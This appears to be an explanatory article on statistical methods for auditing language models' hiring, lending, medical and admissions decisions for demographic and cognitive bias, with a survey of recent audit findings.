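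Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the answer, and repeating the same prompt does not measure that effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that auditors should compare the effect of changing the group with the effect of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. They put 919 medical questions about patients to DeepSeek-R1. Switching the patient's gender changed 14.9 per cent of its answers and rewording a sentence changed 14.1 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Without the comparison, the 14.9 per cent would look like strong evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

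The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the group signal does. In one test, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent as paraphrasing increased from 5 to 60 per cent of the text. Swapping "28F" for "28M" changes a single word, so comparing it with a rewritten paragraph would make almost any bias look negligible. Paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident, which inflates the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect.

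Yang and colleagues also tested two Llama 3.1 models on the scenarios that Tamkin's team wrote. In the larger model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age altered either model's answers significantly more than a paraphrase of the same size.

The tests compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction, so they do not show that the models treat the groups equally. If paraphrases raise the chance of a yes in some scenarios and lower it in others, their effects may cancel out, while a preference for one group adds up over many decisions. A paraphrase baseline helps show whether a model is unusually sensitive to a group signal, but the auditor also has to check whether the changes consistently favour one group.

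Another of their experiments shows why the direction of a shift matters. They gave Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which was a clearly significant bias. But the model usually gave one profession such a high probability that this shift rarely changed its answer, and the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases.

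### Comparing six groups at once

An audit that asks for scores can measure the score spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the groups' versions of an application receive, averaged over all applications. If the six versions of one application score 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 and 76, its spread is 6 points.

Noise alone produces some spread between group scores. In an early draft, Morla's team tried to allow for this by submitting the same application twice and measuring the difference between the two scores. The spread over six groups was about 2.4 times that difference, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. They later realised that six random scores nearly always cover a wider range than two.

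If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two scores differ by 1.128σ on average, while six scores have an average range of 2.534σ. The second figure is about 2.25 times the first, so almost all of the apparent bias in the draft came from comparing six scores with two.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model outputs yes at random 10 per cent of the time, whatever the group, two answers to the same application will differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. The probability that six answers are not all the same is 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, which is 2.60 times as high. The table shows how this ratio grows with the number of groups when there is no bias.

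| Groups compared | Score spread relative to a two-run difference | Share of cases with any disagreement, relative to a two-run flip rate (10% approval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

The remedy is to compare the spread over six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce over six scores. Morla and colleagues estimate the noise spread from repeated submissions of each application, because some applications produce noisier scores than others. In their data, 32 of 40 results were above the noise floor in the original comparison, and 10 were in the corrected one.

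A small but consistent bias may not widen the spread enough to exceed the noise, so they also use a randomisation test. If group makes no difference, the six names attached to an application are interchangeable. They shuffle the group labels within each application 10,000 times, each time calculating the difference between the highest and lowest group averages over all applications. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model probably treats the groups differently. The test can't use the score spread, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the highest and lowest scores for each application.

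### What AgentFairBench found

Morla's team used these methods in their benchmark, AgentFairBench, which tested three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. The models made 7,909 decisions about invented applicants and patients, whose names suggested they were White, Black or Hispanic and male or female. The benchmark had 24 profiles for hiring, 12 for lending and 12 for medical triage. Some prompts told the model to decide directly, while others told it to reason first, simulate a discussion between two reviewers, or say whether it needed more information.

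The researchers analysed 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt. In 23 of them the noise floor was stable enough for a useful comparison, and the median spread was 0.88 times what noise alone would produce. Two combinations, both with Llama, had a spread clearly above the noise, but the randomisation test found no consistent order among the groups in either.

Four other combinations, all in hiring, showed significant differences in the randomisation test after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In each, applicants with White men's names received the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest-scoring group on a 100-point scale. The effect on decisions was largest for Claude Sonnet with the direct prompt, which selected 50.0 per cent of applicants with White men's names and 64.6 per cent of those with Black women's names. The impact ratio was 0.77, just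 below the four-fifths threshold.

These results are good evidence that names influenced some hiring scores, but weaker evidence that the models disadvantage White men in general. The randomisation test does not identify which group differs, and the researchers picked out the lowest-scoring of the six groups after seeing the results. The pattern recurred when they added 12 new hiring profiles, but in a fifth combination, which narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest, 4.5 points below the highest group. The number of significant results also depends on which tests are corrected together. Six results would have been significant under the original plan, which the researchers changed because it counted some of the same data twice.

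They had also expected bias to grow as the prompts asked for more elaborate deliberation. Measured bias did not increase steadily, but the study was too small to rule out such a trend.

### When an audit finds no gap

In Gao's audit, GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.48 points in their favour to 0.21 points in favour of White-sounding names. The gap is not significant, but an audit that was too small could also find no significant gap in a biased model.

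The minimum detectable effect shows how sensitive the audit was. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the standard formula for the smallest effect that a study has an 80 per cent chance of finding:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error for GPT-5.4-mini is about 0.175 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.49 points. The audit would probably have found a gap of 0.5 points, but could easily have missed one of 0.2 points. AgentFairBench is much less sensitive. With 24 hiring profiles and two submissions of each version, it has a 98 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group's scores, but only a 66 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles and three submissions, which would raise the chance of detecting the smaller shift to 97 per cent.

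An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that a gap is small. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap too small to matter, and then checks whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that margin in both directions. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one to exclude a gap beyond the margin in each direction. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.43 points in favour of Black-sounding names to 0.15 points in favour of White-sounding names. If the auditor had chosen a margin of 1 percentage point, below the 1.6-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers, the model would have passed.

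The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it is always possible to pick one wide enough for the model to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins from its results and therefore describes them only as bounds on how large an effect could be. In one experiment the margin was 0.427 standard deviations, which is too wide to be reassuring, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

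A gap can be statistically significant and still lie inside the margin. GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.87), which is very unlikely to be due to chance but is below the 1-point margin. Huang and Hooker point out that a large enough sample will make any gap significant, however small, while a small sample may miss a serious one. They recommend a verdict of pass, fail or insufficient information. A pass would not settle the legal question, because US law has no margin within which an employer may reject someone for her race.

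An auditor can also check whether the whole procedure works by planting a disparity of known size and trying to recover it. Morla's team built a simulated model that took 25 points off the score of every applicant with a Black woman's name, and their software detected the penalty. This rules out a serious fault in the software, but 25 points is about nine times the largest significant difference they found in real models, so the test is little evidence that the software can detect small biases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted disparities of several sizes in triage rankings. Their estimates were 0.48 for a planted disparity of 0.50, 0.19 for 0.25, and 0.08 for 0.10. The confidence interval for the last estimate included zero, so the test could not reliably distinguish a disparity of that size from no disparity.

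### Models that almost always give the same answer

A model that approves every applicant has a gap of zero, a flip rate of zero and an impact ratio of 1, but these results do not show that it would treat the groups equally in harder decisions. The gap must also be small when the model rejects only a few applicants. If it approves 99 per cent of applicants and the two groups are the same size, the gap is at most 2 percentage points, which occurs when every rejected applicant belongs to one group.

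Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether patients needed resources such as laboratory tests or a specialist. The answer was yes in 99 of 100 cases. In simulations based on those answers, two common measures of agreement between paired decisions failed to detect bias, however large it was. Measures based on the model's probabilities still worked, because they can detect a drop in the probability of yes from 95 to 85 per cent even when the answer stays the same.

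Auditors can't see the probabilities behind many commercial models' decisions, so they may have to ask the model for scores or include more borderline applicants. But an applicant who is borderline for one model may be an easy decision for another. Claude Haiku approved 94 per cent of the loan applications that Morla's team wrote to be borderline, while Llama 3.1 8B approved 56 per cent of them. Neither model showed a significant group difference in lending, but the approval decisions are better evidence of equal treatment for Llama, because there was more room for a name to change its decisions.

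## What audits of model decisions have found

Most audits of LLM decisions concern hiring, and most of those use American names to vary an applicant's race or gender. Their best-known finding is that an older model favoured White and male applicants, as many human employers have, while newer models tend to favour Black and female applicants or show no gap. Audits of lending, medicine and immigration are fewer and harder to compare.

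### Who gets the interview

The reversal comes from the audit by Gao and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. The table lists the audit's fourteen models by race gap, showing which group got more interviews and by how many percentage points. "None" means the gap was not significant at the 5 per cent level, before any correction for testing many models.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
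|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | None |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | Women, 0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | None | Women, 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | Women, 5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black, 0.37 | None |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Black, 0.40 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
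| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |

Most of these gaps would be hard to see in an employer's impact ratios. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest race gap, interviewed about 43.5 per cent of applicants with Black-sounding names and 40.5 per cent of those with White-sounding names, a ratio of 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted only a quarter of applicants, about 28 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the men. At such low rates, its gap of 5.8 points gives a ratio of roughly 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

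Gao and colleagues also report that models with a larger race gap tend to have a larger gender gap in the matching direction, and suggest that one change in training moved both. Their published figures give this only weak support, with a correlation of about 0.3 across the thirteen models tested on both, and roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 per cent of applicants in the race audit and 45 per cent in the gender audit, an unexplained difference since the instructions were the same.

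Other hiring audits agree more about gender than about race. The 22 models Rozado tested preferred women overall, and the preference also appears outside American résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score them from 1 to 10, with Japanese names and instructions. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The difference was significant in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, but not in Llama 3.3 70B. The careers in the résumés were not originally Japanese, so the study tests language and format more than the treatment of Japanese applicants.

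An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned the names and qualifications at random. Compared with White men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower, while Black women scored 0.38 points higher and White women 0.22 points higher.

These small differences matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants would pass. A Black woman's chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a comparable White man's, and a Black man's would be 1.4 percentage points lower. The average score for all Black applicants was only 0.07 points below that for White applicants, because the women's advantage offset most of the men's penalty.

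The researchers later added GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3-70b to their audit. All five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower, according to their summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). Gao's team published race gaps for men and women combined, which could also hide a penalty for Black men.

Gaebler and colleagues reported no such penalty in their audit of teaching applications, where the models also generally scored women above men. GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants even when it was given only the résumé and not the interview transcript.

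*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a widely cited 2024 study in which three embedding models favoured White-sounding names. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers used them to compare 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions and selected the closest 10 per cent. White-sounding names had the advantage in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black-sounding names in 8.6 per cent. Black men never had the advantage over White men.

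Those percentages are shares of tests, not applicants, so they do not show how much a Black applicant's chances fell. To reflect the US population, the researchers chose White-sounding names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. Part of the result may come from how familiar a name was to the model. An embedding model also doesn't answer questions, so it may not share the biases of a chatbot that has had more training.

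In tests that vary applicants' names, current models mostly show small gaps between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran found that five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, shortlisted Black and White applicants at rates within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports very small race and gender effects in three current models, even when the researcher tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, casual instructions and talk of "culture fit".

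Larger gaps appear in some other settings. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six downloadable models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive language, and gave non-White candidates lower scores when it hinted in coded terms that they were unwelcome. These effects appeared mainly when the candidate's group was stated explicitly, which is rare in real applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

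### More job offers, lower pay

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models three separate questions about the same 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. The models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, and generally rated women as better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower average pay for women, which an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

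The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined. The largest gap in any one industry was 11 cents, which Mistral produced for consulting jobs. The study began as a 2024 thesis, and the models it tested, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old.

Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in a larger study. They added names, pronouns and short personal descriptions to 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. The estimates were 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews in Gao's audit.

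Names cause only part of that gap. The male versions also described the applicant with words such as "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". A follow-up with 300 résumés and four models varied the descriptions separately from the applicant's name, title and pronouns. A man's name, title and pronouns significantly raised the estimate in four of eight combinations, and the descriptions from the male versions raised it in all eight. An employer relying on these estimates could therefore underpay a woman partly because of how her referees describe her, even after removing her name.

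A model's salary estimates may reflect a real difference between what men and women earn. An employer who based an offer on such an estimate would be practising statistical discrimination.

### Equal averages with unequal rules

Two groups can also have the same average score when a model scores them by different rules. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on invented French software developers. They combined every level of skill, experience, price and reputation with European men's, European women's and Arabic men's names, then paired each profile with 16 projects. The model scored 172,800 pairings from 0 to 10. On average, neither a woman's name nor an Arabic name changed the score significantly.

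However, qualifications affected scores differently depending on the candidate's name and gender. Among men who fitted the project perfectly, those with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than those with European names. But too little experience lowered their scores by 0.071 points less, so among men who lacked experience, those with Arabic names scored 0.045 points higher. A poor reputation on the platform also lowered scores more for candidates with Arabic names. Women lost more points than men for charging too little and fewer for charging too much.

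These differences are tiny compared with the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience, and they come from one model. Still, they show that an auditor's choice of applicants can change the result. A test with only excellent applicants would have found a small bias against Arabic-named men, while one with only inexperienced applicants would have found a small bias in their favour. The researchers work for the freelance marketplace Malt, and chose this model partly because the platform they studied uses it.

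### Rejected by every model

An applicant who faces a biased employer can try another, but an unbiased one is harder to find if many employers use models with the same bias. Kline, Rose and Walters found that discrimination varied greatly among large US companies, so a shift to a few similar models could change who is shut out as well as how often.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured systemic exclusion across ten downloadable models from ten developers. For each of 76 occupations, the study created ten contests between two applicants for a vacancy. It varied the race, gender and age of one applicant and had each model choose 20 times, with that applicant listed first in half of the trials. It counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

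The researchers tested each model before and after post-training. Base models excluded 5.6 per cent of applicants and post-trained models excluded 17.3 per cent. Ten models choosing independently and at random would exclude about 1 per cent.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. Post-trained models followed the match between an applicant's skills and the vacancy more closely, as an employer would want, and some applicants were the weaker of the two. But exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent depending on the applicant's group. The rates differed mainly by age, with the models excluding 20.1 per cent of older applicants and 14.5 per cent of younger ones.

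After post-training, all ten models preferred younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The preference had grown in eight of them, and the average increase across all ten was 3.6 points. Comparing successive versions of one model, Olmo 3, suggests that supervised fine-tuning caused the increase.

The size of the age effect in this test is less certain than its direction. The researchers signalled age by changing only the graduation year, so older applicants had the same jobs and skills after a longer career and may have seemed less accomplished. *Minimal But Conditional* reports the opposite preference, for candidates who appeared more experienced, and traces most of it to how the résumés were written. Auditors testing for age bias have to decide how much experience to give older applicants, a problem that does not arise when they swap names.

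The exclusion rates are also specific to the test conditions. The models were small enough to run on one chip, and they were given summaries instead of full résumés and identical instructions. Employers' systems differ more from one another, so they could agree less.

Disability has received even less attention than age. Keita and colleagues cite one 2024 test in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower if it mentioned disability-related awards. They also cite a review of field experiments that found human employers discriminate against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. LLM audits therefore don't focus on the characteristics for which the human evidence suggests the largest problems.

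### Loans and mortgages

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) asked five models, including GPT-5, how much to lend to a business owner. The descriptions varied the owner's competence, kindness and honesty, and also stated the owner's age, sex and religion. Most models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman. They also recommended between $2,000 and $14,000 more for a Jewish applicant than for a Christian one, and some favoured older applicants.

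US law forbids lenders from considering sex or religion, so even the favourable stereotype would be a problem. However, a lender would not normally know an applicant's religion, and the test shows only how the models decided when they were told it. The same models showed little sign of demographic bias when deciding how long to leave children with a babysitter. The researchers also surveyed 1,000 people, whose demographic biases were weaker and less consistent than the models'. But these people were divided among five scenarios, so the survey could have missed effects that the much larger number of model responses revealed.

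The loan result resembles the salary result. Women often do better than men when a model scores or selects people, and worse when its output is a sum of money. Gerszberg's experiment used the same models for both kinds of answer, but the other comparisons are between separate studies, so the form of the question may not be the only cause of the difference.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) ran a more realistic test on mortgage lending, using real US applications presented as coming from either a mainly White or a minority neighbourhood. Four small downloadable models produced 267,936 decisions. The researchers examined the models' reasons for each refusal as well as the decisions, and found racial disparities in the reasons. These reasons matched those of real lenders poorly, and the match was often slightly worse in the minority version.

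Biased reasons for refusal can harm applicants even if groups are refused at equal rates. An applicant refused for having too much debt can pay some off or dispute the figure, but one refused for "other" reasons doesn't know what to change or dispute. Telling the models to avoid bias widened the gap between groups in how often they gave "other" as the reason.

Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test found no significant effect of applicants' names. It reused the 12 invented applicants from Morla's benchmark, so the agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than two independent audits would be.

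### Patients in an emergency department

A patient's group can be clinically relevant, and medical audits have to allow for this. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, therefore compared nine models' recommendations with doctors' judgments. They gave the models 1,000 emergency cases, each in one version without a social label and 31 versions with different labels. The models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the doctors considered appropriate. They more often recommended advanced scans for patients labelled as having a high income.

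A gap in urgency scores between groups of patients cannot show which group is better off, though a simple gap works well enough for decisions about interviews. Faster treatment may help someone who is seriously ill, but an unnecessary procedure carries risks, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can be demeaning.

Names may have less effect than these explicit labels. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect of names in triage either, but their ranking test could have missed a difference more than three times as large as the one they wanted to rule out.

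### Choosing between immigrants

*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) repeated an experiment in which Americans had played immigration officials and chosen between two applicants. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made 10,000 such choices, with the applicants' sex, country, education, work and other details varied at random. The results imply that if two applicants differed only in sex, GPT-3.5 would choose the woman 58 per cent of the time and GPT-4 63 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for people.

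The human participants would have chosen an Iraqi applicant over an otherwise identical Indian one only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-4. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 for its views, it suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. Its answers were a poor guide to its decisions, which is a reason to audit the decisions directly.

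Both models are now obsolete, and the task covers only admission to the United States. It is also unclear what equal treatment requires here, because immigration law often treats people differently by nationality. An audit of a real visa system would have to start from the rules of the country that runs it.

### What the reversal might mean

Model generations may not differ as Gao's results suggest. GPT-3.5 favoured White and male applicants in Gao's yes-or-no test, but it scored women higher and Black men lower in An's test, and scored both women and minority applicants higher in Gaebler's. The three studies used different tasks, applicants and versions of GPT-3.5. Claude 2.0, another 2023 model, tended to favour women and non-white people in the scenarios written by Tamkin's team, and the models in Gerszberg's study, most of them from 2023, generally preferred to hire women. A preference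 for women was therefore common before 2024. Running Gao's test on several other 2023 models would show whether GPT-3.5-turbo was typical. Some, such as Llama 2, can still be downloaded.

Gao and colleagues attribute the change to post-training. The most direct test is to compare models before and after post-training, as Bone's team did. Their results fit this explanation on average, with post-training making models 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to choose Black and female applicants. But the shift for race came almost entirely from two models. Gemma 3's gap against Black applicants fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Without those two, the average shift was close to zero. The shift for gender also depended heavily on one model, though a shift of 0.5 points remained significant without it.

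This is evidence that post-training can greatly change a race gap, but not that it usually does. The test is also imperfect, because base models follow instructions poorly and make noisier choices. These models were different from the ones in Gao's audit.

Several researchers describe the preference for women or minorities as overcorrection, meaning that developers trained models to avoid familiar prejudices and pushed them too far. Showing this would require a model that disfavoured a group before post-training and clearly favoured it afterwards, along with evidence that the training examples or feedback caused the change. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had preferences near zero after post-training, so they look more like successful corrections. Nemotron Nano 3 favoured women by 3.3 points before post-training and by 9.8 points afterwards, so post-training enlarged an existing preference.

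The preference could be unlawful whatever its origin. US employment law also protects White and male applicants, and in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that majority-group plaintiffs do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. But an audit of a general model does not prove a violation. A claimant would have to show that an employer used such a model and that race or sex affected a real decision. A disparate treatment claim would also require intent, and it is unsettled whether a preference learned by software counts as the employer's intention. Disparate impact would be difficult to prove for most models in Gao's audit because their impact ratios are so close to 1.

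A more favourable reading is that a small preference offsets discrimination elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B's 3.01-point gap in favour of Black-sounding names is larger than the 1.6-point gap against them that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers. Supporters of this view would need to show that the same people lose at one stage and gain at another, and that their gains roughly match their losses. Even then, the preference would violate the norm of equal treatment.

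The evidence so far does not show that bias on one measure matches bias on another. The models that favoured women for a job often suggested paying them less. An's audit found an advantage for Black women but a disadvantage for Black men. In Törnberg's audit, the penalty for African American English was about ten times as large as the advantage of a Black name.

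## Measuring order, anchoring and framing effects

To test for a cognitive-bias effect, an auditor keeps the applicant the same and changes the order, the wording or an earlier decision. One example is BiasBuster, a collection of 13,465 university-admissions prompts that Echterhoff and colleagues wrote.

### Five tests in one admissions office

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Measure |
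|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The order in which the model judges a series of students, and so the earlier decisions it can see | The students | How far each student's admission rate, over all orders, lies from the overall rate |
| Status quo | Whether the prompt mentions having worked with one of four students before | The four profiles | How often the model chooses that student |
| Position | Each student's place in a list of four | The profiles and the question | The share of choices that go to the first two places |
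| Framing | Whether the question is "would you admit?" or "would you reject?" | The profile | The difference in admission rates |
| Group attribution | Whether the prompt calls the student male or female | The rest of the profile | The difference in the share called good at maths |

In the position and status quo tests, the model sees four students at a time from a pool of 16 and chooses one. Every student appears in every position, so a model with no preference for a position would choose each position 25 per cent of the time, however much the students differ in quality. The four models in the study (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) tended to choose students in the first two positions.

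In the status quo version, the prompt adds that the person deciding has already worked with student A in a summer internship. The useful comparison is between A's share with and without the internship, because comparing it with 25 per cent would confuse familiarity with the advantage of being listed first. Every model except GPT-4 chose A less often when the prompt mentioned the internship, whereas people usually favour what they already have.

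### A score that rises with stability

In the anchoring test, the possible anchor is a previous decision instead of a number. The model judges students one after another in a single conversation, where its earlier decisions remain visible, and then judges the same students in other orders. Let r be the overall admission rate and rᵢ the share of orders in which the model admits student i. Echterhoff and colleagues define their score as a distance between two probability distributions, but with only two possible decisions it simplifies to

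score = average of |rᵢ − r| over all students

Suppose a model admits half the students overall. If each student gets the same decision in every order, every rᵢ is 0 or 1 and the score is 0.5. If each student is admitted in half the orders, the score is 0. A higher score therefore means that the model is more stable, and should not be read as more bias.

The highest possible score also depends on how many students the model admits. A perfectly stable model that admits a fraction r of students scores 2r(1 − r), which is 0.5 if it admits half of them, 0.18 if it admits a tenth, and 0 if it rejects everyone. GPT-4 scored 0.25 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.36, but without their admission rates in this test, these scores do not show which model was more stable.

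Even a corrected score would not show that earlier decisions pulled later ones towards them, because a model that answered at random would look equally unstable. An auditor could test for anchoring by comparing the model's decisions on the same student when the preceding decision was an admission and when it was a rejection.

### Would you admit, or would you reject?

In BiasBuster, GPT-4 admitted 37.5 per cent of students when asked whether to admit them, and 78 per cent when asked whether to reject them. This difference looks like the human framing effect.

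A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 had a general tendency to answer "no", which would produce this result however the model interpreted rejection. It answered "no" to 62.5 per cent of the questions about admitting students and 78 per cent of those about rejecting them. If both questions covered the same students, at least 40.5 per cent of them got "no" both times. GPT-3.5-turbo leaned towards "yes". It answered "yes" to 68.5 per cent of the questions about admitting and 48 per cent of those about rejecting, so on the same assumption at least 16.5 per cent of students got "yes" both times.

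Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, developed a way to separate these causes, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models. The models had to say whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Half of the prompts printed "yes" as the first option and half printed "no" first. Let Y be the measured pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first, and N the pull towards "yes" when "no" comes first. Then

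pull of the word "yes" = (Y + N) / 2

pull of the first position = (Y − N) / 2

Both run from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, had a Y of −0.91, the largest in the study. It consisted of a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last.

Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B to test whether a model favours the affirmative answer regardless of its label. Sonnet 4.5 showed no such preference, but GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning favoured the affirmative answer with a pull of 0.42, although its Y was only −0.08 and not significant. A test that only reverses the question, like BiasBuster's, would have detected almost no bias in GPT-5.6-Luna.

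An auditor of an admissions tool can use the same design, presenting "admit" and "reject" in both orders and under neutral labels. The auditor can also let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. When Huang did this, two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the decisions.

Borderline cases matter here as much as in an audit of names. Huang describes the probability of choosing a course of action under the two versions as

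p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is how strongly the model favours that course on separate rating scales, m is the pull of the wording, and s is larger for models that hedge more. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. For a student about whom the model is evenly divided (θ = 0), the probability of admission would be 73 per cent under one wording and 27 per cent under the other. For a strong student (θ = 0.8), it would be 99 and 95 per cent. An auditor who tested only strong students would find a gap of 4 points in a model whose gap on borderline ones was 46.

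### A group audit under another name

In psychology, group attribution error is applying an impression of a group to its individual members. In BiasBuster's test for it, Llama-2-7B classified 25.7 per cent of women and 57.8 per cent of otherwise identical men as good at maths. GPT-3.5-turbo did so for 65 per cent of women and 56.5 per cent of men, and GPT-4's rates for the two groups differed by 2 percentage points.

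This audit compares matched applications that explicitly signal the applicant's group, so the relevant norm is equal treatment. Calling the result a cognitive bias adds the claim that an overgeneralisation about women caused it, which the test does not examine.

Llama-2-13B had a gap of only 0.3 points, but it rated fewer than 1 per cent of either sex as good at maths. Llama-2-7B likewise had almost no framing effect because it rejected nearly every student under both questions. Echterhoff and colleagues mark results this extreme as failures to follow the instructions. All four models are now obsolete, so BiasBuster's results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers also used BiasBuster to test remedies, such as having a model rewrite the prompt.

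### Larger collections of tests

Malberg and colleagues extended the approach to 30 effects and 200 management decisions. Each test has a control version and a version with one added influence. In an anchoring test, a marketing manager chooses what share of a budget to spend on social media, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87 per cent. In simplified form, the score is

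score = k × (|control answer − y| − |second answer − y|) / the larger of the two distances

where y is a reference value and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score matches the human bias.

The division makes scores comparable across scales, but it can exaggerate small shifts. Suppose the reference value is 90. A model that moves from 30 to 60 covers half the distance to it and scores 0.5, while one that moves from 80 to 90 scores 1.

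Across 20 models, most from 2024, the average score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing. Each of the 30 effects appeared in at least some models. Models again showed the reverse of the status quo effect, tending to prefer change.

Malberg's team also scored a program that picked answers at random. Its average score was close to zero because its errors cancelled out. But when the team averaged only the size of each effect, ignoring its direction, the random program scored 0.54 and the real models 0.36. An average that ignores direction therefore measures erratic behaviour as well as bias.

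Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight effects. They report answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because an 11 per cent mortality rate means that 89 per cent of the first surgeon's patients survive.

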